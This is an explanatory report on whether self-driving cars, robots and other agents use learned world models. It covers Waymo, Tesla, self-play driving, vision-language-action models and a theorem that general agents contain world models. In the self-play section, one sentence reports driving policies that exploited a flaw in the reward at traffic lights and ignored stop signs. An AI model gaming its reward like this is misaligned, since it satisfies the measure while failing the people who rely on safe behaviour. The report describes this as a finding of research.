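The prediction module may also fall short of a world model. In the simplest version, it forecasts the other cars' movements once, before the planner proposes any paths, so the forecast is the same for every path. That does little harm if the other drivers have already decided where to go. But a driver in the next lane might make room for a merging car 20% of the time if the merging car waits and 80% of the time if it starts to edge over. A planner that uses 20% for both paths may sit at the end of the slip road until the traffic clears.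 To see that edging over works better, it needs a separate forecast for each action, which a world model provides.

### Copying human drivers

An end-to-end system replaces the chain of modules with one network that takes in sensor data and outputs a path or steering commands. Developers usually begin by training it to copy human driving. A network that predicts what other drivers will do can also predict what a human would do in the self-driving car's place, and the car can use that prediction as its policy. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu et al., 2022) lists MultiPath, a network for forecasting vehicles' paths, as an example of behaviour cloning.

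End-to-end driving networks are attractive because nobody has to write the cost function. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, gives the example of a large puddle in the road. The car can drive through it or briefly enter an empty oncoming lane, and the better choice depends on how far ahead the road is visible. In a post quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, Elluswamy argues that networks trained on human driving learn such value judgements from the data.

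The weakness is the usual one for imitation, that small mistakes lead to unfamiliar situations. People rarely drift towards the kerb, so recordings contain few examples of steering away from it. Suppose a network makes 15 decisions a second on a ten-minute trip, or T = 9,000 in all, and the probability of a mistake at each one is ε = 1 in 100,000. If the car always recovers at once, the expected number of bad decisions is

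εT = 0.09

But if one mistake puts the car in unfamiliar territory, where every later decision is also bad, the expected number is about

εT² / 2 = 405

Doubling the length of the trip doubles the first figure and quadruples the second. Real cars fall somewhere in between because they often recover.

Copying can also teach a network the wrong reasons for an action. In a June 2026 talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy (2026) estimated that 30 seconds of input from a car's cameras and other sensors comes to roughly two billion tokens, from which the network has to produce two, one for steering and one for acceleration. With so much input, the network could learn to brake because tree branches are shaking. The drivers in the earlier example, who braked for obstacles missing from the data, would mislead a network that copied them in much the same way.

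### What Waymo added in 2022

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, tested a remedy in the same year as Vendrov's post. Lu and colleagues, most of whom worked there, combined imitation with model-free reinforcement learning. They trained a policy π to maximise

E[ Σ γᵗ Rₜ ] + λ E[ log π(a | s) ]

The first term is the discounted reward the policy earns in a simulator. The second, weighted by λ, rises with the probability the policy gives to the actions human drivers took in the recordings. Both terms guide the policy where recordings are plentiful, but it relies mainly on reward in situations the recordings don't cover.

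Because imitation already taught normal driving, the reward could be very simple. One part was

R = min(d − 1, 0)

where d is the distance in metres to the nearest vehicle. A gap of 3 metres gives a reward of 0, and a gap of 0.4 metres gives −0.6. The other part penalised driving too close to the edge of the road.

The training data came from over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. A classifier identified the segments in which an existing Waymo planner would probably have had a collision or a near miss. On the hardest of these, the combined method failed, by colliding or leaving the road, 38% less often than imitation alone. It also did about 40% better than reinforcement learning alone, which produced swerving and abrupt acceleration. Imitation alone was good at easy scenes, so the benefit came mostly from rare and dangerous ones.

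All of this took place in simulation, where the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements. If the policy braked early, a recorded car behind it would not slow down. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls such replays insufficient and argues for simulated traffic that reacts to the car. But Waymo kept the reinforcement learning, and its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes using it to train the company's driving software in a simulator, with a separate "Critic" model evaluating the software's driving.

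### What runs in the car and what runs in the simulator

Waymo calls the Waymo Foundation Model, the large network behind its current system, a "world model". The network makes predictions, but it also handles perception and generates the car's trajectory. It is too big to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller networks to imitate it. On the road, one of these smaller networks forecasts other road users' behavior and proposes trajectories. A separate layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any that risks a collision.

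This keeps part of the traditional design, since the car still predicts the traffic explicitly and checks a plan before carrying it out. But the check only accepts or rejects a plan, rather than choosing the best of many candidates. Waymo's two posts don't explain how many paths the network proposes, how it chooses between them, or whether the forecasts change with the car's own plan. If the network usually proposes one good path and the check passes it, most of Waymo's driving comes from a policy whose output is tested for safety.

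The system also contains a vision-language model, which uses images and text to interpret unusual scenes. It might recognise that a vehicle ahead is on fire and suggest another route even though the lane is clear. Waymo considers such models too slow to control the car in real time.

Waymo's most literal world model does not drive its cars. Waymo (2026) introduced the Waymo World Model, a version of Google DeepMind's environment generator Genie 3 that produces matching camera and lidar data. It meets the narrow definition of a world model because it takes the car's actions as input. Engineers can use it to simulate what would have happened if the car had kept going instead of yielding, or to simulate rare events such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. Waymo describes it only as a simulator. Its predictions would be most useful for rare events, but they are also hardest to check there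 because few real recordings exist for comparison.

Tesla separates choosing actions from predicting their results more sharply. Elluswamy describes two networks. The first takes in camera images, navigation data, sound and the car's own motion, and outputs the next action. It can also output detected vehicles, a 3D reconstruction or an explanation in words, which helps engineers understand its mistakes. The second is a world model. It learns from the same recordings to take the previous state and the action and generate the next state as video from eight cameras.

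Tesla runs the two networks in a loop to test new software. In one case, a human driver had taken over because the car passed too close to someone walking a dog at night. Engineers replayed the scene with a newer policy, which left more room. Elluswamy adds that Tesla can also use the simulator for reinforcement learning, but nothing in the talk suggests that the car consults it while driving. When another car skidded and hit a barrier, a Tesla slowed down before the skidding car bounced back into its path. Elluswamy attributes this to training on many such cases, so the Tesla's response needn't have involved planning.

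Wayve, a British company, also develops end-to-end driving. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, said in an interview with Sequoia Capital that the company wants one network that can adapt quickly to many manufacturers' vehicles. For simulation and testing, Wayve uses separate world models called GAIA, which generate driving video in response to the car's actions. Nvidia's Alpamayo is a vision-language-action model, which takes in images and text and outputs movements, in this case a path for the car. It writes out its reasoning before the path and may mention what a pedestrian could do next, but it doesn't simulate the result of each option. Nvidia offers it mainly as a large model that developers can use to train smaller ones for cars, along with a simulator for testing them.

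| Developer | Predictions consulted while driving | Simulator for training or testing |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Forecasts of other road users, and a check on each proposed path | Waymo World Model and other reactive simulators |
| Tesla | No separate world model described | Neural simulator that generates video from eight cameras |
| Wayve | No separate world model described | GAIA |
| Nvidia (Alpamayo) | Written reasoning, but no separate world model | A simulator released with the model |

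Like Dreamer, a policy that learns inside a learned simulator is still model-based in the broader sense. Developers have already put a policy trained this way into a driver-assistance system. But if a company uses its simulator only to test finished software, the car is model-free.

The two leading companies disagree about what should run in the car. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that purely end-to-end networks had not proved safe enough for a service as large as Waymo's. Elluswamy argues that separate modules are easier to debug but limit how good the whole system can become, because information gets lost between them. Both have a product to defend, and neither offers a test in which only the architecture differs. On safety, Waymo's experience deserves more weight because Waymo has tried both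 approaches and driven much further without a person in the car.

### Learning to drive by self-play

GIGAFLOW is the best evidence that an agent can learn to drive without human examples or a learned world model. Marco Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple described it in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025). Copies of one policy drove together in a fast, simple simulator for 1.6 billion kilometres, almost four times the distance that Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver by June 2026. The policy learned by model-free reinforcement learning, as OpenAI Five did in Dota 2. It then beat earlier systems on the CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax driving benchmarks, including tests based on recorded human traffic.

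The simulator gave the policy the positions of nearby vehicles directly, so it never had to detect them from sensor data. All three benchmarks are also simulations. Human behaviour is a more serious problem. A policy that drives only among copies of itself can settle on conventions that no human follows, and *SPACeR* (2025) identifies this gap between self-play and human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using such policies in real traffic.

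A later attempt ran into this problem. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes policies that learned by self-play on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where the researchers hope to deploy them. In constructed tests, the policies got through junctions without collisions and almost always turned from the correct lane, but they performed worse than GIGAFLOW on CARLA and Waymax. They ignored stop signs, exploited a flaw in the reward at traffic lights, and relied too much on other vehicles to cooperate. Human drivers might be less willing to make room than copies of the policy.

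More varied practice greatly reduces collisions. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports tests among vehicles that followed a simple driving rule. Without human data, the at-fault collision rate fell from 42.8% after training on 10 maps to 5.8% with 1,000 maps and 3.8% with 50,000. With 100 maps, adding half an hour of human driving data lowered the rate from 28.9% to 16.8%, but adding three hours lowered it only to 21.8%. Even a rate of 3.8% would be unacceptable on a real road.

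Like Swift in drone racing, these policies weaken the claim that an agent needs to plan, but they don't show whether developers can train such an agent without a good model of other drivers.

### How far these cars have driven

Waymo is by far the largest operator with recent figures available here. It had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Its service covered 14 cities by September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In California alone, it completed 1.53 million driverless rides that month, according to state data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

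On its safety page, Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 and compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

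The figures imply that Waymo's cars had about three serious-injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo did this analysis itself, but others can check the crash reports it used, because operators have to file them with the federal regulator. The comparison adjusts for where Waymo drives but leaves out freeways, and its adjustment for minor injuries not reported to the police is only a national estimate. These problems are unlikely to explain a 95% difference.

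The cars also get human help. Hubbard counts 161,824 times that Waymo's remote staff assisted a car in California between July and September, or about once every 206 miles. In the same period Waymo reported 201 collisions, counting even the lightest contact. This rate of 6.0 per million miles is the lowest in the seven quarters for which the state has published such figures.

Tesla's own total from July 2026 is 380,000 driverless miles, about one seven-hundredth of Waymo's (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). At the human rates in the table, people driving that distance would have about 1.4 injury crashes and 0.08 serious ones. An absence of serious crashes is therefore almost no evidence about whether Tesla's cars are safer than people.

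The fleet has grown since. *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Fred Lambert, 2026) reports a federal estimate of about 1,000 vehicles, though many are probably not in service. By November, the regulator had recorded eight crashes involving the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built taxi, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Most of the eight were minor, and four involved the fully autonomous version. Tesla's remote operators caused some of the company's robotaxi incidents. The crash rate can't be calculated without the distance driven.

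The gap between Waymo and Tesla doesn't show which architecture is better either. Waymo's cars have lidar, radar and detailed maps, while Tesla's driving network relies mainly on cameras. Waymo has also been developing its system since 2009. Any of these factors could matter more than whether the car explicitly forecasts traffic.

### Does Vendrov's claim still hold?

Driverless taxis are mostly model-based. The operator with by far the longest driverless record in these figures still explicitly predicts what other road users will do and checks each path before following it. This is more than a policy reacting to sensor data, though it is a weaker form of planning than the traditional method of comparing many candidate paths, and its learned parts don't follow LeCun's design.

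The answer changes if cars with a human supervisor count. Elluswamy reports that Tesla's self-driving software is in 1.3 million vehicles and has driven over 10 billion miles. That is about 37 times Waymo's driverless total, and the network that drove those miles has no separate world model. The miles are weak evidence of safety because a person had to be ready to take over, but customers still pay for the software. "Model-based architectures dominant" therefore overstates their position in the whole market in 2026.

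In training and testing, however, learned world models are becoming more common. Vendrov's 2022 description was based on planners that people had largely written by hand. Since then, Waymo, Tesla and Wayve have built large learned simulators that predict the results of a car's actions. If reinforcement learning inside these simulators becomes the main way cars learn, self-driving will be strong evidence for learned world models, even if cars never use them while driving.

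Tesla could eventually show whether a car needs explicit forecasts to drive safely. If a fleet drives N million miles without a serious-injury crash, we can be 95% confident that its true rate of such crashes is below 3/N per million miles. Tesla would therefore need about 14 million driverless miles without one to show that it beats the human benchmark of 0.21 per million miles. Showing that it matches Waymo's rate would take hundreds of millions.

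## Do embodied and video-based agents still lag behind language models?

Robots that handle objects, such as those that fold laundry, and agents that act on video more generally still lag well behind language models in reliability and in the range of work they can do. But they have improved since 2022. The best can follow instructions in unfamiliar kitchens, and some do commercial work with occasional human help. Most of this progress came from networks that first learned from text and images and then copied people operating robots. Learned world models have also helped, mainly during training.

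### What the 2022 claim rested on

In *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, Vendrov wrote of the "relative stagnation" of embodied and video-based agents but named no systems. The contrast with language models was easy to see at the time. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and could translate or answer trivia questions without separate training for each task. The nearest equivalent among agents was Gato, a single network DeepMind presented in May 2022 that imitated experts in 604 tasks, including playing Atari games and stacking blocks with a real robot arm. It had 1.2 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of GPT-3's total, and in many tasks fell well short of the experts it copied.

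OpenAI's VPT, from June 2022, learned to play Minecraft from about 70,000 hours of online video. The videos didn't show which keys the players had pressed, so OpenAI paid people to play for about 2,000 hours, recorded their key presses, and trained a network to work out the keys from the frames before and after each action. This network labelled the online videos, and a policy learned to imitate the labelled play. After further training by reinforcement learning, the policy could sometimes make a diamond pickaxe, which takes a skilled player over 20 minutes.

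Robot learning was on a smaller scale. RT-1, which Google announced in December 2022, had only 35 million parameters. According to *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026), Google had built three test kitchens and bought 13 robots for this work. Over 17 months, people remotely operated the robots through more than 130,000 attempts at tasks such as opening drawers. The field was making progress in 2022 but had nothing comparable to GPT-3, so Vendrov's "relative" was fair.

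### Why robots fell behind

Text records its writer's actions, but a video of a cook doesn't record the motor commands a robot would need to make the same movements. VPT could recover the missing actions because everyone in its videos played the same game with the same controls, whereas a cook's hands and a robot's gripper have much less in common.

Real-world trials are also slow. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million answers during its reinforcement learning. Google's 13 robots, at their pace, would have needed nearly 58 years to make as many attempts. Yang adds that expert demonstrations often cost much more to collect than records of whether an attempt succeeded, which limits how far developers can get with imitation alone.

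Checking whether a robot has succeeded is also expensive. A program can mark a maths answer instantly, but a person has to inspect the shirt a robot has folded, then crumple it again for the next attempt. *RoboDojo* (2026) describes a benchmark for two-armed robots in which three people score every real-world trial without knowing which policy they are watching. For a larger test in *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) hired up to 30 full-time operators to run the robots, reset the scenes and judge the results.

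Video adds a computing problem because a robot has to process a stream of images quickly enough to move in time. A language model can safely spend minutes on a maths problem, but a robot that pauses that long while pouring water will cause a spill. Google's RT-2 was too big to run on the robot, so it ran in a data centre and sent commands over the network.

Martin Hebert, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, suggests that the task is harder. He told O'Brien that picking up a mug involves the geometry of the scene, the motion of the hand and the contact with the cup, and is "much more complex" than predicting the next word. He may be right, but the difficulty of the task is hard to separate from the shortage of data, because nobody has yet trained a robot on nearly as much relevant experience as a language model gets.

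### How a vision-language-action model works

RT-2, announced in July 2023, was the first vision-language-action model (VLA). Google took a network trained on text and images from the web and trained it further on recordings of people operating robots. In one test Lee describes, researchers asked the robot to move a Coke can to a photograph of Taylor Swift. Given the instruction and a camera image, the network output a row of numbers that set the gripper's next position, angle and opening width. The arm moved a few inches, the camera took a new picture, and the cycle repeated. No robot recording had included Taylor Swift, so the network must have learned what she looks like from the web.

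RT-2 wrote its movements one number at a time. Many newer VLAs add a smaller network, the action expert, that generates a whole stretch of movement at once, often by a method called flow matching. In training, engineers take a recorded stretch of movement, A, and mix it with random noise of the same size, ε:

x = (1 − τ) ε + τ A

loss = ‖ v(x, τ, o) − (A − ε) ‖²

τ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the mix of noise and movement, and o stands for the instruction and the robot's observations. The network v learns which direction leads from the noise to the movement. To generate a movement, it starts from pure noise and takes several small steps in the direction it predicts.

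The noise keeps the network from averaging different demonstrations. Suppose half the demonstrators moved the gripper 10 centimetres to the left of a vase, and half moved it 10 centimetres to the right. A network that minimised its average squared error would average the two movements and hit the vase. With flow matching, different noise leads to different movements, so each attempt goes either left or right.

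π0.7, a 2026 model from the start-up Physical Intelligence, works in this way. It combines a language model with four billion parameters and an action expert with 860 million, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. The technical paper, *π0.7* (2026), explains that the action expert takes five steps from noise to produce 50 actions, or one second of movement on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 and then switches to a newly generated stretch.

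A basic VLA learns by imitation and draws on a great deal of general knowledge, but it doesn't predict what its movements will do. Its success is therefore evidence for pretraining by prediction but not for planning.

### New kitchens, new appliances and practice

Former Google roboticists who had worked on RT-2 helped found Physical Intelligence. Its π0.5 model, from April 2025, could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes absent from its training data, although Physical Intelligence called it "far from perfect". Google DeepMind took a similar approach with Gemini Robotics, which builds on its Gemini language models. Version 1.5, from September 2025, pairs a VLA with a second model that breaks long tasks into steps.

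Robots trained only by imitation are slow and prone to mistakes, so Physical Intelligence added practice. *π∗0.6* (2025) describes RECAP, a model-free method in which a robot attempts a task many times and people sometimes step in to correct it. A value function learns from these attempts to estimate how well the task is going. Movements that turned out better than the value function predicted get a "good" label, and the policy learns which movements go with that label. When the robot is working, engineers set the label to "good". The method more than doubled successes per hour on some of the harder tasks and roughly halved failures.

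π0.7 learned from recordings of that practice, among much other data. Each recording came with notes on its speed, its quality from 1 to 5 and whether it contained mistakes. The notes let the model learn from failures without copying them, because in use the prompt always asks for quality 5 and no mistakes. The single general model matched the separately trained specialists at folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes, and worked faster than they did on some of the laundry and the boxes. When the company left out the robots' own attempts, performance fell on all of these tasks.

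Physical Intelligence also tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were absent from its training data, giving it sequences of three to six instructions. It did much better than π0.5 and π0.6. *π0.7* (2026), the company's announcement, reports that the model also folded shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although its training data included no laundry done with those arms. Its success rate matched that of expert operators who had an average of 375 hours of remote-control experience but were using those arms to fold shirts for the first time.

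In the other example, a robot had to put a sweet potato in an air fryer. With a single instruction it got only part of the way, but it did much better when a person talked it through the steps. The task wasn't entirely new, since the company found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer and some related ones in a public dataset. Success also depended heavily on wording. In an early version of the experiment, half an hour of rephrasing the instructions raised the success rate from 5% to 95%, according to BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence, a hot robotics startup, says its new robot brain can*. The robot evidently had the skill already, but a customer couldn't have relied on it. The company also ran these tests itself.

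### Worlds made of video

Several companies are building video generators that could give robots a cheaper place to practise. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, released in August 2025, turns a text description into a scene that a user can move around in at 24 frames a second, and keeps it consistent for a few minutes. Nvidia's Cosmos-Predict also responds to actions, according to the classification in *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #5*, so a robot can act inside the generated video and respond to the results. Both can meet the narrow definition of a world model.

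Atlas, which World Labs introduced in September (*Atlas*, 2026), is a less clear case. It can often reconstruct a real place from two or three photographs, and it generates up to a minute of video along any camera path the user draws. But moving a camera changes only the view, and a robot also needs to predict what will happen when it pushes a cup. World Labs says world models should help robots plan, though the robotics use it describes for Atlas is converting video of real places into simulations.

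SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind presented in November 2025, is an early example of an agent that practised in generated worlds. It uses a Gemini model to play 3D video games from the screen with a virtual keyboard and mouse. It first learned from recordings of people playing, then practised by itself while other Gemini models set tasks and scored its attempts. Some of this practice took place in worlds generated by Genie 3. SIMA 2 completed about twice as many tasks as its predecessor, but it also had a much stronger language model and did most of its training in ordinary games, so the generated worlds can't explain much of the improvement.

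In MIT CSAIL's *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models*, Vincent Sitzmann, a computer vision researcher at MIT, describes a more basic obstacle: "the model just outputs pixels, and pixels don't control a robot."

### Predicting the video and the movement together

World-action models are an attempt to solve that problem. They predict how a scene will develop and also produce the movements. In one common form, the prediction has two parts:

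p(o′, a | h) = p(o′ | h) · p(a | h, o′)

Here h is the robot's observations so far and its instruction, o′ is the future video, and a is the movement. The first part predicts a video of the task going well. The second, called inverse dynamics, infers which movement would lead from the present to that future, much as VPT's labelling network inferred which keys a player had pressed.

*GE-Act 2.0* (2026) describes the advantage in training data. The video part can learn from ordinary footage with no recorded actions, and the inverse dynamics part, like a planner's world model, can learn from failed attempts. Dyna Robotics (2026) reports training its DYNA-2 model on over a million hours of first-person video of people. By comparison, the 1,800 demonstrations for *RoboDojo*'s real-world tasks come to less than 18 hours. Dyna also claims in a press release that its robots improve predictably with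 more human video.

A basic world-action model predicts one desirable future and then tries to bring it about, which isn't planning in LeCun's sense. A planner uses p(o′ | h, a), the future given a proposed movement, to compare several movements. If the world-action model's predicted video shows a cup sliding into a gap that is too narrow, the model has no step for considering a different gap.

Supporters argue that world-action models should still overtake VLAs. NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* contends that VLAs have reached a limit because they have to learn from robot data how words and images relate to movement, whereas a video network already models how scenes change. NVIDIA has an interest in this claim because it develops the Cosmos world models. *World Action Agent* (2026) finds weaknesses in both approaches. Training a vision-language model to output actions may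 damage its general understanding, but a world-action model also needs robot data to translate its predicted video into robot commands.

Direct comparisons are scarce, and the two most relevant ones seem to conflict. Fast-WAM did well without generating any video when it acted, and *AR-WAM* (2026) and *MV-WAM* (2026), like Zhu, conclude that predicting the future helps mainly during training. But π0.7 did better on unusual requests, such as one for an object to eat soup with, when it also received a generated image of how the scene should look after the current step.

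The two results can both be right. The π0.7 paper attributes the gain to the picture generator's semantic knowledge from its own pretraining. A picture of a gripper holding a spoon shows the policy which object to pick up, and would add little if the policy already had that information. So the π0.7 result is weak evidence that robots benefit from predicting physical consequences.

### How large is the gap now?

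For perception, the best recent measure is a benchmark of 544 easy questions from Google. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, arranged the questions in families of four close variants and asked each one six times. Besides ordinary accuracy, they calculated how often a model would get four tries at all four variants right:

reliability = Π C(cⱼ, 4) / C(6, 4)

Here cⱼ is how many of the six answers to variant j are correct, C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four answers from n, and Π multiplies the results for the four variants. If a model answers three variants perfectly and makes one mistake on the fourth, it gets 23 of 24 answers right, or 96%, but its reliability for the family is only 5/15, or 33%.

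| Model | Accuracy, single try | Reliability, maths and symbols | Reliability, vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 83.3% | 62.4% |

Across 18 models, visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, mostly because the models misjudged positions or miscounted objects. The number of visual questions doesn't fully explain this, since only 58% of the questions include an image. Extra reasoning barely helped with vision. Lowering Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort reduced its reliability by 42 points on maths but by only 3 on vision. People, by contrast, made the fewest mistakes on the visual questions.

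The researchers chose questions that earlier models had gotten wrong, which exaggerates the weakness. The weakness is also shrinking fast. GPT-6 Astra scored 73.9% on vision, and its successor scored 90.2%. Tasks that require looking back and forth across an image may be harder. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), the best model in July solved 10.6% of 85 such problems, while three people averaged 96.1%. Stronger models have come out since.

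Good visual perception isn't enough for a model to control a robot well. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra operate robot arms without a separate robot policy. The model chose each movement from camera images, then observed the result before choosing the next.

| Test of GPT-6 Astra | Success rate |
|---|---|
| LIBERO-Plus, simulated household tasks | 83.5% |
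| RoboTwin 2.0, simulated two-armed tasks | 76.0% |
| *RoboDojo*, simulated tasks including precise and long ones | 26.9% |
| LIBERO-GeoMotion, simulated tasks with exact angles and paths | 11.1% |
| Real robot, without demonstrations | 40% |

On LIBERO-Plus, the language model almost equalled π0.5, a specialised VLA with an official score of 83.9%. The language model was helped by demonstrations in its prompt, which raised its success rate from 64% to 86% in a smaller experiment. It was extremely slow and used over a million tokens per attempt in that experiment. On the real robot, it did basic pick-and-place reliably but failed some other tasks every time.

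The largest independent test supports the same conclusion. In September and October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues compared five VLAs and three leading language-model agents at 124 sites, including homes, food courts and factories. Evaluators watched two systems attempt the same task without knowing which was which. Across 5,699 comparisons, the language-model agents rivalled the VLAs, even though the VLAs had trained on data from the same types of robot. None of the systems completed tasks reliably.

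The researchers also gave each VLA 100 demonstrations of each of 20 tasks and tested it again. On a humanoid robot, no VLA completed any of the five tasks, and the best got 23% of the way on average. No model was best on every robot, and agreement between the rankings on different robots was 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Language models are far more consistent. For example, one that writes good Python will usually write good Java too.

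Robots are nevertheless starting to do commercial work. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that in February 2026, a laundry robot running π0.6 worked without help 92% of the time and a warehouse robot packed 165 items an hour. The remaining 8% is about 38 minutes of an eight-hour shift, which could be good enough for a business because one person could look after several robots. A customer quoted by Physical Intelligence still has a remote team that steps in when its robots get stuck.

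By October, outside companies could adapt Physical Intelligence's latest models to their own robots (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). They do this by uploading data and fine-tuning a model for their application, whereas an office worker can use a language model for a new task by typing a request. Self-driving cars are further ahead than other robots, but they do only one job.

### Are world models closing the gap?

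The fact that robots lag doesn't show that they need world models. Their gains since 2022 have several sources, so we can't assume that world models caused them. VLAs took their general knowledge from networks trained on text and images, and Physical Intelligence then made its robots faster and more reliable through model-free practice. Language-model agents also succeeded in Nguyen and colleagues' tests, which suggests that better general models can improve robots even without robot training.

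The failures are better evidence for world models. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra usually understood the task but often failed to anticipate what its movements would do. In one simulated task, it kept reaching for a mug from above although a microwave door was in the way. An agent that predicted the result of each movement could have rejected that one before trying it. But a recorded demonstration also solved the problem. Once the prompt included the demonstrator's movements, the model turned the arm and finished the task.

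World models may also spread through robotics for reasons unrelated to planning. *Should we predict pixels for world models in robotics?* forecasts that video generators will lead research on world models for robots for two or three years, largely because film and social media companies will pay for better ones anyway. Robotics similarly got depth cameras from video games. If that happens, many robots will contain a network that learned to predict video, and researchers will need a test like Fast-WAM's to find out whether the robots use its predictions when they act.

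## Do systems trained without a separate world model learn one anyway?

An agent trained without a separate world model may still learn one inside its policy. Researchers have proved that an agent able to pursue a wide enough range of multi-step goals must encode how its environment works. They have also found plans and board positions encoded inside networks trained without a separate model. But other networks predict very well even though they encode an incomplete or wrong model of the world. Even an accurate model inside a policy lacks some of the practical advantages of a separate one.

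The roboticist Rodney Brooks made the best-known case against world models. In *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), he criticised robots such as Shakey, from the late 1960s, which sensed their surroundings, built a model, planned inside it and then moved. They worked in mostly static rooms that people had partly arranged for them, and they were extremely slow, mainly because perception and modelling took so much computing. Brooks's slogan was "The world is its own best model", and his robots kept checking their sensors instead of planning inside a model. One did better than the Cart, an earlier model-building robot, on comparable tasks with much less computing.

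Brooks allowed robots some memory but claimed that a complete internal model is impossible to obtain and unnecessary for competent action. However, people had programmed these robots with a small set of behaviours, such as avoiding obstacles, so their success is weak evidence about agents that must handle many different goals.

### Reading a model from an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) analyzes such agents mathematically. It assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, that its rules never change, and that the agent sees the whole state and can get from any state to any other.

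A goal may be a single condition, such as reaching a certain state, or a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between sequences. Its depth, n, is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. A general agent is one that meets the following condition, called a regret bound, for every goal up to depth n:

P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) P(best possible agent succeeds)

Here δ is the agent's maximum failure rate relative to the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, this agent must succeed at least 60% of the time.

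Suppose each time a robot pushes a door, the door opens with probability p = 0.7 and then swings shut. A researcher who doesn't know p lets the robot choose between trying to open the door at most k times in its next ten pushes and trying to open it more than k times. The robot must first raise its left arm for "at most k" or its right arm for "more than k", so the researcher can tell which goal it chose without watching any pushes.

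| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | more than 5 |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | more than 6 |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | at most 7 |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | at most 8 |

A perfect agent switches to "at most k" when k reaches 7. Dividing 7 by the ten pushes gives an estimate of 0.7 for p. An agent with a δ of 0.4 might not switch until k reaches 8, which would give an estimate of 0.8. It can stay with the other option at 7 because that option's 38% chance of success is more than 60% of the 62% chance it would get by switching.

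The researcher can repeat this for every state, action and possible next state to obtain a complete world model. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in each estimate, p̂, is limited by

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

A goal of ten pushes has a depth of 21, because each push involves two subgoals and the opening arm movement adds one. At that depth, the largest possible error for the door is about 0.14 for a perfect agent and 0.19 for one with a δ of 0.4. With 1,000 pushes, an observer could infer p from a perfect agent's choices to within about 0.014.

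They also tested a simpler version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At a goal depth of 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents with 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for agents with 10,000. The procedure worked even though every agent failed some goals completely, which violates the theorem's assumption. However, the agents were model-based, so the experiment shows that the procedure can extract a world model, but not that model-free agents contain one.

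### Which agents the theorem leaves out

An agent that pursues only immediate goals needs no world model, because it only has to know which action is most likely to work. Richens and colleagues prove that we can't infer anything about the transition probabilities from an agent's performance on such goals, even if it is perfect. For example, if a door is equally likely to open when pushed or pulled, either choice is optimal, whether the chance of it opening is 1% or 99%. Similarly, a recommender that ranks posts by the expected immediate response has little need for a world model.

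The proof also requires an agent that accepts many different goals. OpenAI Five had only one, winning at Dota 2, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, even if its policy accounted for rewards far in the future.

The error bound is also too loose for rare events. If something happens once in 1,000 tries, the bound after 1,000 tries is about 0.001, which is as large as the event's probability. An agent could treat the event as impossible and still count as general. Many of the events that matter most for a self-driving car are this rare.

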